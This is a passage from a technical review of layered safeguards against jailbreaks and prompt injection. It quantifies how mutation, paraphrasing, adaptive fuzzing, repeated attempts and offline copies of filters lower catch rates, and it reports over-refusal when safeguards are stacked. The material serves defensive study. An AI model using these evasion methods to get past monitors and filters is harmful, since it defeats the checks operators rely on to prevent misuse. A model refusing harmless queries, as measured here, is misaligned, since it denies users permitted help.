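Combining the reminder with safety training made the model refuse far more harmful queries, but it also answered only 62% of the harmless queries on MOSSBench. If the two safeguards had added refusals independently, it would have answered about 84%. As in the seven-layer stack, combining two safeguards that change the model's behaviour caused more refusals than expected from their separate results.

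Long and colleagues recommend pairing a safeguard that shifts refusals with one that improves discrimination, but their results only partly support this. Adding intention analysis to the reminder helped on MM-SafetyBench without reducing the share of harmless queries answered, but it made almost no difference on MOSSBench. They tested only safeguards that alter the model or its input, so the results don't show how external filters would combine.

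### Memory defences on harmless tasks

Stacking layers need not cause many refusals if the layers rarely block anything. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an AI agent's stored memories. The test included no attacks. The agent read five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them, and Bhowmik ran each arrangement three times.

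Two of the defences, a set of pattern rules and a check on where text came from, never blocked anything. The origin check couldn't, because the conversations contained no information about origin. An LLM that screened for anomalies blocked 0.4% of messages. The fourth defence, an LLM filter that judged each memory as the agent retrieved it, dropped 2.2% of retrieved memories.

A small false alarm rate per memory can still affect many questions, because the agent retrieves ten memories for each one. If the mistakes were independent, a 2.2% rate would remove at least one memory from 20% of questions, by the formula at the start of this section. The actual figure was 14.9%. An annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, and the author decided four unclear cases. The content justified dropping only two of the 50. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but dropping them changed a correct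 answer to a wrong one in only three cases.

Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from any single defence or from all four together, although a small loss could have gone undetected given the uncertainty of 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. The stack used 4.5% more tokens, 1.5% for anomaly screening and 3.0% for the memory filter. In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the memory filter, but later traced 2.9 points of that to using a different model to answer the questions when the filter was on.

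This is encouraging evidence about defences that seldom act, but we can learn little from it about stacks whose layers often block harmless text. Bhowmik cites a much larger effect from the AgentDojo tests, where false alarms from a single prompt injection detector reduced GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

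## How mutation lowers the catch rate of one layer

The catch rates in the running example come from a fixed list of 1,000 attacks. But an attacker can alter an attack before sending it, and a layer that catches the original (the *seed*) may miss the altered copy (the *mutant*). *Fuzzing* means automatically generating and testing many mutants. In 2025, Hackett and colleagues reported that altered prompts could get past several guardrails then in use. Later studies show more clearly how far catch rates fall and which remedies help.

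### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began as a way to find bugs in software. In the late 1980s, Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs, and between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. Later fuzzers started from valid inputs, changed them slightly, and kept any changed input that made the program run new parts of its code.

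A fuzzer for guardrails works in much the same way. It starts with a pool of seeds, picks one, mutates it and tests the mutant. It then either discards the mutant or adds it to the pool, where later rounds can change it further.

What a fuzzing test measures depends on which mutated prompts the fuzzer keeps. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante et al., 2026) fuzzed 97 harmful requests to check whether two models refuse as reliably as their developers' documents claim. Its fuzzer keeps any mutant that reads naturally and stays close in meaning to the original request, however the models respond. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda et al., 2026) tested a fuzzer that keeps the prompts a detector gets wrong and builds the next round from them. The first method shows how a system handles ordinary variation, while the second concentrates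 on the detector's weaknesses, so the same detector will look worse under the second.

Fuzzing a guardrail is harder than fuzzing a program in one respect, because a mutated input that gets past the guardrail may no longer be a harmful request, whereas a program crash is always a fault.

### What a mutation removes

Mutations fall into four broad classes:

- **Character-level** mutations change letters, capitals, spacing or punctuation.
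- **Wording** mutations substitute words or rephrase sentences.
- **Format** mutations put the same text into a different structure, such as a data file.
- **Rewriting by a language model** produces a new version of the whole request, sometimes over several rounds.

A mutated input gets past a layer when the mutation removes the feature that the layer detects. Pattern rules detect particular strings of characters, so rewording an attack can be enough to get past them. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a small set of rules on 60 attack templates and on 300 paraphrases written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the paraphrases, the block rate fell from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to 0% for attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions.

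These percentages are imprecise because the rules blocked only 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks and 2 of the 8 original extraction attempts. Maiorano had also told Gemini to avoid the originals' trigger words, which makes the test especially hard for rules. A larger set of defences did no better than the rules alone when Maiorano sent the prompts slowly. In an earlier, faster run, it had appeared to block almost everything, paraphrased or not, because the prompts tripped a limit on requests per second.

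A mutated attack that still reads like ordinary prose gets past a likelihood filter because its perplexity stays below the threshold. Character-level mutations tend to raise perplexity, so they can make an attack easier for this filter to catch even though they hide it from pattern rules.

Trained guard models learn which features of a text tend to go with the label "harmful". Some of those features reflect meaning and others only style, so rewording a text can lower its harm score even if the meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of two polite refusals. One received a safety score of 0.98, and the other, which contains the word "unsafe", received 0.41.

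They then had a model paraphrase a large set of responses and measured how often at least one paraphrase changed a guard model's verdict. This happened for 36% to 75% of the responses confidently rated unsafe, depending on which of the six guard models was tested, and for less than 1% of those confidently rated safe. The 36% to 75% range overstates the effect of a single paraphrase, because a response counts if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. Some of the percentages in that range probably also come from small groups, since few responses were confidently rated unsafe.

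A probe's score depends on the protected model's activations, which change with everything in the prompt. In tests on Vicuna-7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that requests embedded in fluent text scored 66.4 points lower on their middle-layer probe than the same requests sent plainly. The highest-scoring embedded request reached −10.5, below the blocking threshold of −5.2, so the probe blocked none of them. Their other probe, which reads an earlier layer, was weak even before mutation. It was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it mostly detects topic or style.

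Small changes should affect an LLM judge less because it evaluates meaning, but a rewrite can still obscure the purpose of a request. In the Gemini tests described at the start, the judge missed attacks rewritten by another model more than twice as often as short attack prompts. An output filter receives the mutated prompt only if it is also given the conversation, so mutation affects it mainly by changing what the model writes.

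### Block rates by attack class

Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 100 harmful requests in three forms. Some prompts contained the plain request, others added a fixed string of characters as a suffix, and the rest put the request in fluent text chosen by an automated search. These are the block rates with Vicuna-7B as the protected model:

| Layer | Plain | Suffix | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
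| Anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood filter looks perfect or useless depending on which column's inputs an evaluator tests. The middle-layer probe would look strong if tested only on plain requests.

The fluent column doesn't isolate the effect of mutation, because the search ran separately against each layer and used that layer's verdicts. An attacker who didn't know which layers were in place might do worse.

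The guard model's steady performance doesn't extend to every class either. Having a language model rewrite the requests raised the attack success rate against it from 3% to 19%. The same method succeeded on only 22% of requests with no layers in place, so the guard model seems to have stopped very little of what would otherwise have worked, although the comparison is rough because each rate comes from a separate search. The rewriting method also tested far fewer candidates than the fluent search, typically 24 per request compared with 720.

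With Llama-2-7b-chat as the protected model, the two filters and the guard model had the same block rates as before, since none of them reads the model's activations. The middle-layer probe did much better, blocking 94% of plain requests, 93% of those with the suffix and about half of the fluent ones. But the last figure is weak evidence of protection, because the fluent prompts the probe blocked were those for which the search had found no way past it, and the attack had succeeded on only one of those requests with no layers in place.

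### The effective catch rate

A layer that faces several classes of attack has a different catch rate for each. Its *effective catch rate* is their average, weighted by how often each class occurs:

effective *d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *w* is a class's share of all attacks and *d* is the layer's catch rate on that class. Unaltered attacks count as a class, and the shares add up to 1. With made-up numbers for layer B, the guard model in the running example, the calculation is:

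| Class | Share of attacks | B's catch rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Character-level | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Wording | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Format | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| **Effective catch rate** | | | **69%** |

B's catch rate on its original test set is still 80%, but its miss rate on this mixture is 31% instead of 20%.

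Attackers choose the mix of attacks, so a layer's effective catch rate can change even if the layer does not. If every attacker used a language model to rewrite their attacks, B would catch 40%. For the middle-layer probe on Vicuna-7B, the effective catch rate is 80% when 90% of attacks are plain and 10% are fluent, and about 45% when they are evenly split. In the same tests, the likelihood filter's effective catch rate equals the share of attacks that carry the suffix.

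If the rates for each class stay fixed, the effective catch rate can't fall below the lowest of them. An operator who doesn't know the weights can therefore use that lowest rate as a cautious estimate, provided the test covers the classes attackers will use.

### Mutants that no longer work

A *valid mutant* still achieves what its seed was meant to achieve. If validity and evasion are independent, the share of mutants that both get past a layer and still work is:

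working misses = share of mutants that are valid × miss rate on mutants

Suppose a layer catches 90% of seeds and 50% of mutants, and all the seeds work but only 40% of the mutants do. Of 100 seeds, 10 get through and work. Of 100 mutants, 50 get through, but only 20 of those work. Mutation therefore raises the miss rate from 10% to 50%, but the share of inputs that both get through and work only doubles, from 10% to 20%.

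Without independence, working misses could range from 0% to 40%. They would be 40% if all 40 valid mutants were among the 50 that get through, and 0% if all 40 were among the 50 that the layer catches.

Fewer of the mutants that get through will probably work than independence predicts, because a mutation that accidentally removes the harmful part of a request also removes the reason to block it. Moshood and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 1,836 mutants on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a sample of 150 mutants, 89.3% kept the harmful intent of their seeds. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the seed but seemed to comply with the mutant, and only 28.2% of those mutants had clearly kept the intent. If the same were true of the 50 mutants that got through in the example above, only 14 would work.

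Even valid mutants often failed to get a harmful answer. After checking the responses as well, Moshood and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 312 cases. With each mutant counted once for every model that had refused its seed, the apparent failure rate was about 9% and the confirmed rate about 0.6%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because people reviewed only the cases that the judges had flagged. The mutants had already passed automated checks for grammar and, in most cases, similarity of meaning, so those checks cannot replace human review. The study tested the models' own refusals, and the overlap between validity and evasion could differ for a separate guard layer.

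Mutation can also weaken an attack whose intent remains clear. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a test in which a language model repeatedly paraphrased 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them less similar to known ones. The first stage of the defence, which looks for this similarity, let through 16.1% of the paraphrases. Only 3.3% of all the paraphrases also got past the second stage, and 1.4% succeeded against the protected model, compared with 4.9% of the originals. About 42% of the paraphrases that got past both stages worked, compared with about 71% of the originals that got past the second stage. This limits how much paraphrasing helps an attacker, but the attacker could still send the originals.

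Catch rate alone can also make a layer look more useful than it is, because some of the prompts it blocks would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 prompts from their searches to every layer around Llama-2-7b-chat. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of them but made almost no difference to which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked.

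### Detector accuracy under fuzzing

HASTE, the system built by Chen and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares three classes of mutation on one detector, a small open classifier for prompt injection. GPT-4o generated new attacks from a set of seeds, the system fuzzed them, and the detector classified them together with an equal number of harmless prompts. The table gives its accuracy over five rounds:

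| Mutation | Accuracy in round 1 | Lowest accuracy in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Wording | 67.4% | 65.3% |
| Character-level | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Format | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All three | 71.8% | 70.4% |

Almost all of the fall in the catch rate happened in the first round. Changing the wording had the largest effect, and the detector did slightly better against all three classes of mutation together than against wording changes alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mutations may counteract one another, but they didn't test this explanation.

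These accuracies aren't catch rates. When half of the prompts are harmless:

accuracy = ½ × (*d* + 1 − *f*)

An accuracy of 65.3% therefore means only that the catch rate *d* is about 31 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate *f*. The detector could catch 31% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack while blocking 69% of harmless prompts. Both are possible because HASTE also fuzzes the harmless prompts, to stop a retrained detector from treating fuzzing itself as a sign of an attack.

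Results on a separate set of prompts suggest that false alarms were a large part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues applied all three mutations to that set, the share of harmless prompts that the detector correctly allowed fell from 70.4% to 27.6%. The detector's catch rates on four types of attack each changed by less than three points, and three of them rose. Chen and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for wording changes alone, so wording changes may have caused more missed attacks.

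The detector missed many attacks when HASTE built each round only from the detector's earlier mistakes. Combined with wording changes, this reduced accuracy to 37.0% in the first round and 31.8% in the tenth. Even if the detector had been wrong about every harmless prompt, 31.8% accuracy would mean it missed at least 36% of attacks. It isn't clear how many of those attacks would have worked, because a judge model scored the prompts before HASTE fuzzed them.

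### Normalising text before detection

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before a layer checks it. It can remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters and decode encoded passages. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) puts this step before its pattern rules so that they can match disguised text.

The clearest measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which have the same weakness. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), normalisation restored 97% of documents exactly after an attack with invisible characters, and every detector returned to its original performance. One detector had wrongly flagged 98.5% of human writers during the attack, and normalisation brought this back down to 1.0%. After attacks with look-alike letters alone, detection recovered to 86–104% of its original level. When the attack had also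 swapped words, recovery was as low as 16%, because normalisation cannot identify which words the attacker changed.

Decoding can work just as well when the layer recognises the encoding. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that caught all 100 of its encoded test prompts after decoding them. The guardrail caught every example of a different kind of disguise only when its threshold was lowered from 0.25 to 0.03. The lower threshold caused no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, but it might cause some on other traffic.

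*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) reports that normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time in a system that retrieves web pages for a model. It helped mainly against invisible characters and could miss look-alike letters inside blocks of code. Replacing letters can also damage legitimate text, since a rule that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a question written in Russian.

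How much normalisation raises the effective catch rate depends on how common character-level mutants are. In the example for layer B, perfect normalisation would raise the catch rate on these mutants from 70% to 80%. They are only a fifth of all attacks, so the effective catch rate would rise from 69% to 71%.

Normalisation can do harm if developers also apply it to the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that this removes the altered examples a detector could learn from. Its final detector trains on raw text and normalises text only when in use.

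### Retraining on mutants

Developers can also add correctly labeled mutants to a layer's training data. Chen and colleagues did this with prompts from HASTE and tested the retrained detectors on prompts they had held out. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to between 92% and 94% after five rounds for every version that used fuzzing or built on the detector's mistakes. Training on newly generated attacks without either method did not improve accuracy after five rounds but raised it to 92.8% after ten, so the harder examples mainly reduced the number of rounds needed in this test.

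The overall accuracy hides a trade-off. The next table gives results on fuzzed prompts for the original detector and for a version retrained on fuzzed prompts generated from its mistakes:

| Prompts | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, correctly allowed | 27.6% | 89.7% |
| Role-play attacks caught | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| Attacks with a misleading purpose caught | 97.3% | 94.0% |
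| Obfuscated attacks caught | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Other attacks caught | 92.1% | 90.6% |

Retraining corrected most of the false alarms, but the detector caught slightly fewer attacks in three of the four groups. For role-play attacks, the miss rate rose from 1.6% to 5.5%. Retraining is probably still worthwhile, because the original detector was unusable on fuzzed text. Another version lost up to ten points in some attack groups. But Chen and colleagues list identical results for that version with and without fuzzing, even though its overall accuracy differs, so one of those rows may be an error.

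Pinneri and Louizos retrained guard models without new human labels. They grouped each response with its paraphrases and trained the model to give every member of the group the same target score. Setting the target to the mean of the original scores made the models more consistent, partly by pushing them towards calling everything safe, and reduced their accuracy. A more cautious target, which usually leans towards the less safe scores in the group, raised average accuracy on a standard test by about 2.5%. For the larger version of Llama Guard, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 44.5% to 24.7%.

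The benefit only partly carried over to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. For responses that Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 58.3% to 37.0%. For those it had confidently rated safe, the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. Another model, Granite Guardian, also had a rise for responses confidently rated safe, from 18.9% to 26.9%. Retraining on one set of mutations may therefore leave a layer vulnerable to others, and can make it more likely to block harmless text in an unfamiliar style.

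### Voting over altered copies

Defenders can use mutation too. One safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack gives the model four altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over its responses. This works if small random changes break the attack, so that most copies lead to a refusal.

A majority vote makes the more common response even more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the safeguard makes three altered copies of an attack and the model responds to each independently. If the model refuses 70% of altered copies, the majority is a refusal 78% of the time. If it refuses only 30%, the majority is a refusal 22% of the time, so the vote makes the attack more likely to succeed.

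To see whether voting helped, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared attack success rates on identical prompts with and without it. They used prompts from a search against the unprotected model and from a search against the voting safeguard:

| Protected model | Source of prompts | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Search with no safeguard | 76% | 54% |
| Vicuna-7B | Search against voting | 74% | 60% |
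| Llama-2-7b-chat | Search with no safeguard | 15% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Search against voting | 42% | 53% |

Voting helped Vicuna-7B but not Llama-2-7b-chat. Llama-2's increase from 42% to 53% could be due to chance, since it comes from only 100 prompts. Another possible explanation is that altering a prompt sometimes disrupts Llama-2's refusal instead of the attack, so most of the copies get an answer.

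Voting did much better against the fixed suffix, the kind of fragile attack it was designed to stop. It reduced the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 32% to 5%, and no suffix attack succeeded on Llama-2. But voting requires the protected model to generate four responses to every prompt, and it increases refusals of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, the refusal rate rose from 8% to 20% on the matched harmless prompts and from 16% to 31% on OR-Bench prompts.

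## Repeated mutation and the chance that one attempt gets through

Mutating an input can lower the catch rate on each attempt, and it gives the attacker another input to try whenever one fails. An attacker who eventually gets through may have found a weakness or may only have tried many times.

To separate the two effects, suppose that every attempt has the same chance *M* of getting past the stack, whatever happened to the earlier ones. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *M*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *M*)ᵏ, so:

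chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through = 1 − (1 − *M*)ᵏ

The stack in the running example has an *M* of 0.8% on its original attacks. If mutation doubles each layer's miss rate, *M* rises to 6.4%. The formula then gives:

| Attempts | *M* = 0.8% | *M* = 6.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 48% |
| 50 | 33% | 96% |
| 100 | 55% | 99.9% |

The lower catch rate raises the attacker's chance of getting through on a single attempt from 0.8% to 6.4%. Over 50 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 33% at the original catch rate and 96% at the lower one. An attacker needs 87 attempts for a better-than-even chance against the original stack, but only 11 once mutation has doubled the miss rates.

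When *k* × *M* is small, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is roughly *k* × *M*, so halving the miss rate helps about as much as halving the number of attempts. These figures cover only getting past the layers. To estimate the chance of a harmful answer, *M* should be the share of attempts that both get past the layers and produce a harmful answer.

### When some requests are easier than others

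In practice, attempts rarely all have the same chance, because some harmful requests are much easier to disguise than others. Suppose that for 80% of requests each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and for the other 20% it has a 5% chance. The average is 1.08%. Putting that average into the retry formula gives the wrong answer:

| Attempts per request | Retry formula with the average | Actual share of requests that succeed |
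|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 66% | 27% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 71% |

After 100 attempts, nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded, but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones have. Almost all the remaining requests are hard, so the next attempt has on average only a 0.11% chance of succeeding, a tenth of the chance at the start.

Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs instead of attempts. Varying difficulty helps the defender here because repeated attempts fail on the same requests, although it helps the attacker when it makes layers miss the same attacks.

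The 27% is an average over requests. For easy requests, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 99.4%. An operator therefore needs to know whether the easy requests include the most dangerous ones.

### Power-law curves

Studies that let a model attempt each task many times have found a regular pattern in the average success rate. If *S* is the share of tasks that succeed within *k* attempts, then:

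−log *S* ≈ *a* × *k*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Once most tasks have succeeded, −log *S* is nearly equal to the share that have not. If *b* is 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut that share by a factor of about 3.2. The share falls as a power law, which is much slower than the exponential fall that the retry formula predicts for a single task.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that both patterns can hold at once. If requests' success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share still unsuccessful after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every request had a 50% success rate instead, only 0.2% would be left after 9 attempts and practically none after 99. The slow decline comes from the few requests with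 success rates close to zero, which make up a growing share of those left.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of success rates *p* is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A smaller *b* means that more requests have tiny success rates, so the curve falls more slowly.

The theory fits jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts. For each individual prompt, −log *S* fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over prompts followed a power law for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, but rose faster for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Every prompt succeeded against Llama within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average.

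An operator can use this to forecast the results of many attempts by estimating each request's success rate from a limited number of attempts, fitting a distribution to those rates and calculating the average for larger *k*. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method estimated *b* with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve itself. The forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because a request that fails 1,000 times could have a success rate of 1 in 5,000 or of zero. The two methods agreed less closely on the jailbreak data than on mathematics problems.

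### Attack success by number of attempts

Some developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, give success rates for more than one attempt. The figures below are for prompt injection against Anthropic's models. They measure whether the attack succeeds, so they include the model's own resistance. Where the sources give a separate result with added safeguards, the table uses the result without them. The last column applies the retry formula to the rate for one attempt.

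| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Retry formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 results, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

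The retry formula overestimates success in every row, and the gap is widest for large numbers of attempts, as expected if some attacks are much harder than others. A simple model in which 63% of cases succeed 7.5% of the time per attempt and the rest never succeed reproduces the Opus 4.5 results. It gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for 10 and 63% for 100. The fit doesn't prove that 37% of cases are safe, because cases with very low success rates would look the same after 100 attempts.

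Opus 5 is far more resistant than the older models and its competitors in the same test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. Cheaper models may be less resistant. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks on its use of graphical interfaces.

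The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The chance that an attack succeeds at least once in many attempts depends on how successes are spread across scenarios, as well as on the average success rate per attempt. In tests of Claude's Chrome extension, Anthropic found that improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% of attempts. If every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent, a 1.4% rate would mean a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the successes all came from 1.4% of scenarios in which the attack always works, the chance would still be 1.4% after 100 attempts.

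Developers also test against different attackers. VentureBeat contrasts a 31.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in browser tests with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The Opus test used an attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour, while the OpenAI score covers known attacks, so subtracting 0.963 from 1 doesn't give a comparable rate.

Browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

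### Why adaptive search can beat random mutation

The retry formula suits an attacker who mutates at random and learns nothing from failure. An adaptive attacker uses each result to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can change along the way. Let *M*ⱼ be the chance that attempt *j* gets through, given that all the earlier ones failed. Then:

chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through = 1 − (1 − *M*₁)(1 − *M*₂) … (1 − *M*ₖ)

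This equation holds whether or not the attempts are independent. With random mutation of a single request, every *M*ⱼ is the same, while a good search makes *M*ⱼ rise with *j*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a mutated input gets past a layer only if two separate changes are both right, and that a random try at either change is right 10% of the time. An attacker who mutates both at random gets them right together in 1% of attempts, so success takes 100 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell when one change is right, they can keep it and work on the other, which takes about 10 attempts per change, or 20 in all.

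The saving depends on the attacker seeing partial progress, which is possible when a layer returns a score showing that a mutant has come closer to the threshold. Operators therefore have a reason to keep scores private and return only "blocked", so that a near miss gets the same reply as a hopeless attempt. The attacker still learns which attempts succeed and can build on those.

Adaptive search can also do worse than random mutation if it keeps refining one poor seed, because its attempts resemble each other and tend to fail for the same reason. Good fuzzers therefore use different seeds for some attempts. Feedback can still help a great deal, as it did when the fuzzer that Chen and colleagues tested built on the detector's mistakes.

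### An exponential formula for evasion

Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, proposes a formula for how quickly an adaptive fuzzer wears down a defence. In an AI browser, an assistant reads web pages and acts on them for the user, and the fuzzer tests whether hidden instructions can divert it. The formula is:

evasion(*i*) = 1 − *e*^(−λ*i*) × initial catch rate

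Here *i* is the number of rounds of fuzzing and λ is the fuzzer's learning rate, which Cohen puts at about 0.23 for an advanced model. At *i* = 0, evasion is the initial miss rate. With that λ, the catch rate then falls by about 20.5% of its current value in every round.

The formula assumes that each round weakens the defence by the same proportion, that λ is the same for every defence, that the fuzzer never runs out of useful changes, and that the defender doesn't respond. Under these assumptions, the catch rate falls towards zero however strong the defence was at first. After ten rounds, a defence with an initial catch rate of 99.2% has an evasion rate of 90%, and one with an initial catch rate of 80% has an evasion rate of 92%. The initial catch rate makes little difference by then, but only because of the formula's assumptions.

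An exponential curve isn't evidence of learning either, because a fuzzer that learned nothing would produce the same curve. If the initial catch rate is 100% and evasion means at least one success by round *i*, the curve's formula is the retry formula with *M* fixed at 20.5%.

The formula also disagrees with the paper's own table for six AI browsers and browser extensions, all of which start by blocking every simple attack:

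| Round | Evasion from the formula | Evasion in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0–8% |
| 5 | 68% | 19–31% |
| 10 | 90% | 58–74% |

Evasion in the table rises slowly at first and then faster, whereas the formula rises fastest at the start, so no single λ can fit both the early and late rounds. Matching the first browser's results would require a λ of 0.007 at round 3 and 0.11 at round 10.

The table is a projection. Cohen describes its values as illustrative and says the test agent was an in-house simulation, although the abstract presents the 58–74% range as a finding about tested products. Neither the formula nor the table measures how fast real defences fail. To measure that, a researcher would have to run the fuzzer against a real defence many times and record the success rate at each round.

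### Failed attempts as evidence

The retry formula assumes that an attacker can fail any number of times without consequence. But an operator who links requests to accounts can treat repeated triggers from one person as evidence that they are attacking the stack.

In the running example, the stack flags 99.2% of attacks and 3.47% of harmless requests, so an attack is about 29 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless request. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attacks. If flags are independent, an account whose first request is flagged has a 0.3% chance of being the attacker's. If the first three requests are flagged, the chance is 70%, and after four it is over 98%.

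Now suppose the operator closes an account at its fifth flagged attempt, and that every blocked attempt counts as a flag. The attacker fails to get anything through only if the stack blocks the first five attempts, so:

chance of success before closure = 1 − (1 − *M*)⁵

This chance is 3.9% when *M* is 0.8% and 28% when *M* is 6.4%. Without the limit, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 33% chance at the lower *M* and a 96% chance at the higher one. Adding the limit therefore lowers that attacker's chance more (to 28%) than restoring the original catch rates would (to 33%). Waiting between attempts no longer helps, because it doesn't remove the flags already counted.

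Variation between requests makes little difference over so few attempts. In the example with easy and hard requests, at least one of five attempts succeeds for 4.9% of requests, compared with 5.3% from the retry formula. But about 92% of those successes are on the easy requests, so closing accounts works best if developers also make the layers better at catching easy requests.

Ordinary users can also reach the limit. With a false alarm rate of 3.47%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 27% chance of getting at least five flags, assuming false alarms are independent. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported for its later classifiers, reaching five would take about 10,000 requests on average. Some users, such as security researchers and chemists, would probably get there much sooner. An operator can reduce the harm to them by counting only recent flags, considering the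 share of an account's requests that were flagged, or having a person review the account before closing it.

Account limits are much weaker against someone with several accounts. With *n* accounts, the attacker gets 5*n* attempts, and the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − *M*)⁵ⁿ. Ten accounts give 50 attempts, which brings the chances back to 33% and 96%. The limit still makes the attack harder if new accounts require payment or proof of identity, and the operator may be able to recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

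Testing offline also weakens the limit, because failures on the attacker's own computer produce no flags. Suppose an attacker has exact copies of layers A and B and sends only mutants that get past both. If C's misses are independent of the other layers' misses, each attempt on the live service has a 10% chance of getting through instead of 0.8%. The chance of success within five attempts rises from 3.9% to 41%, without extra accounts. Imperfect copies help less, but the attacker may still be able to use them to screen out many mutants that would have failed.

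An attacker who tests offline may succeed before the operator has seen enough flags to act. The operator then has to find the successful attack and stop it from working again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists threat intelligence and rapid-response options for jailbreaks, alongside real-time classifiers, among its protections against chemical and biological misuse.

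## Mutation against the whole stack

When mutation doubles the miss rate of every layer in the running example, the joint miss rate *M* rises eightfold, from 0.8% to 6.4%, and the stack's catch rate falls from 99.2% to 93.6%. More generally, if mutation multiplies layer *i*'s miss rate by *r*ᵢ, and the layers miss independently both before and after mutation, then:

new *M* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ × old *M*

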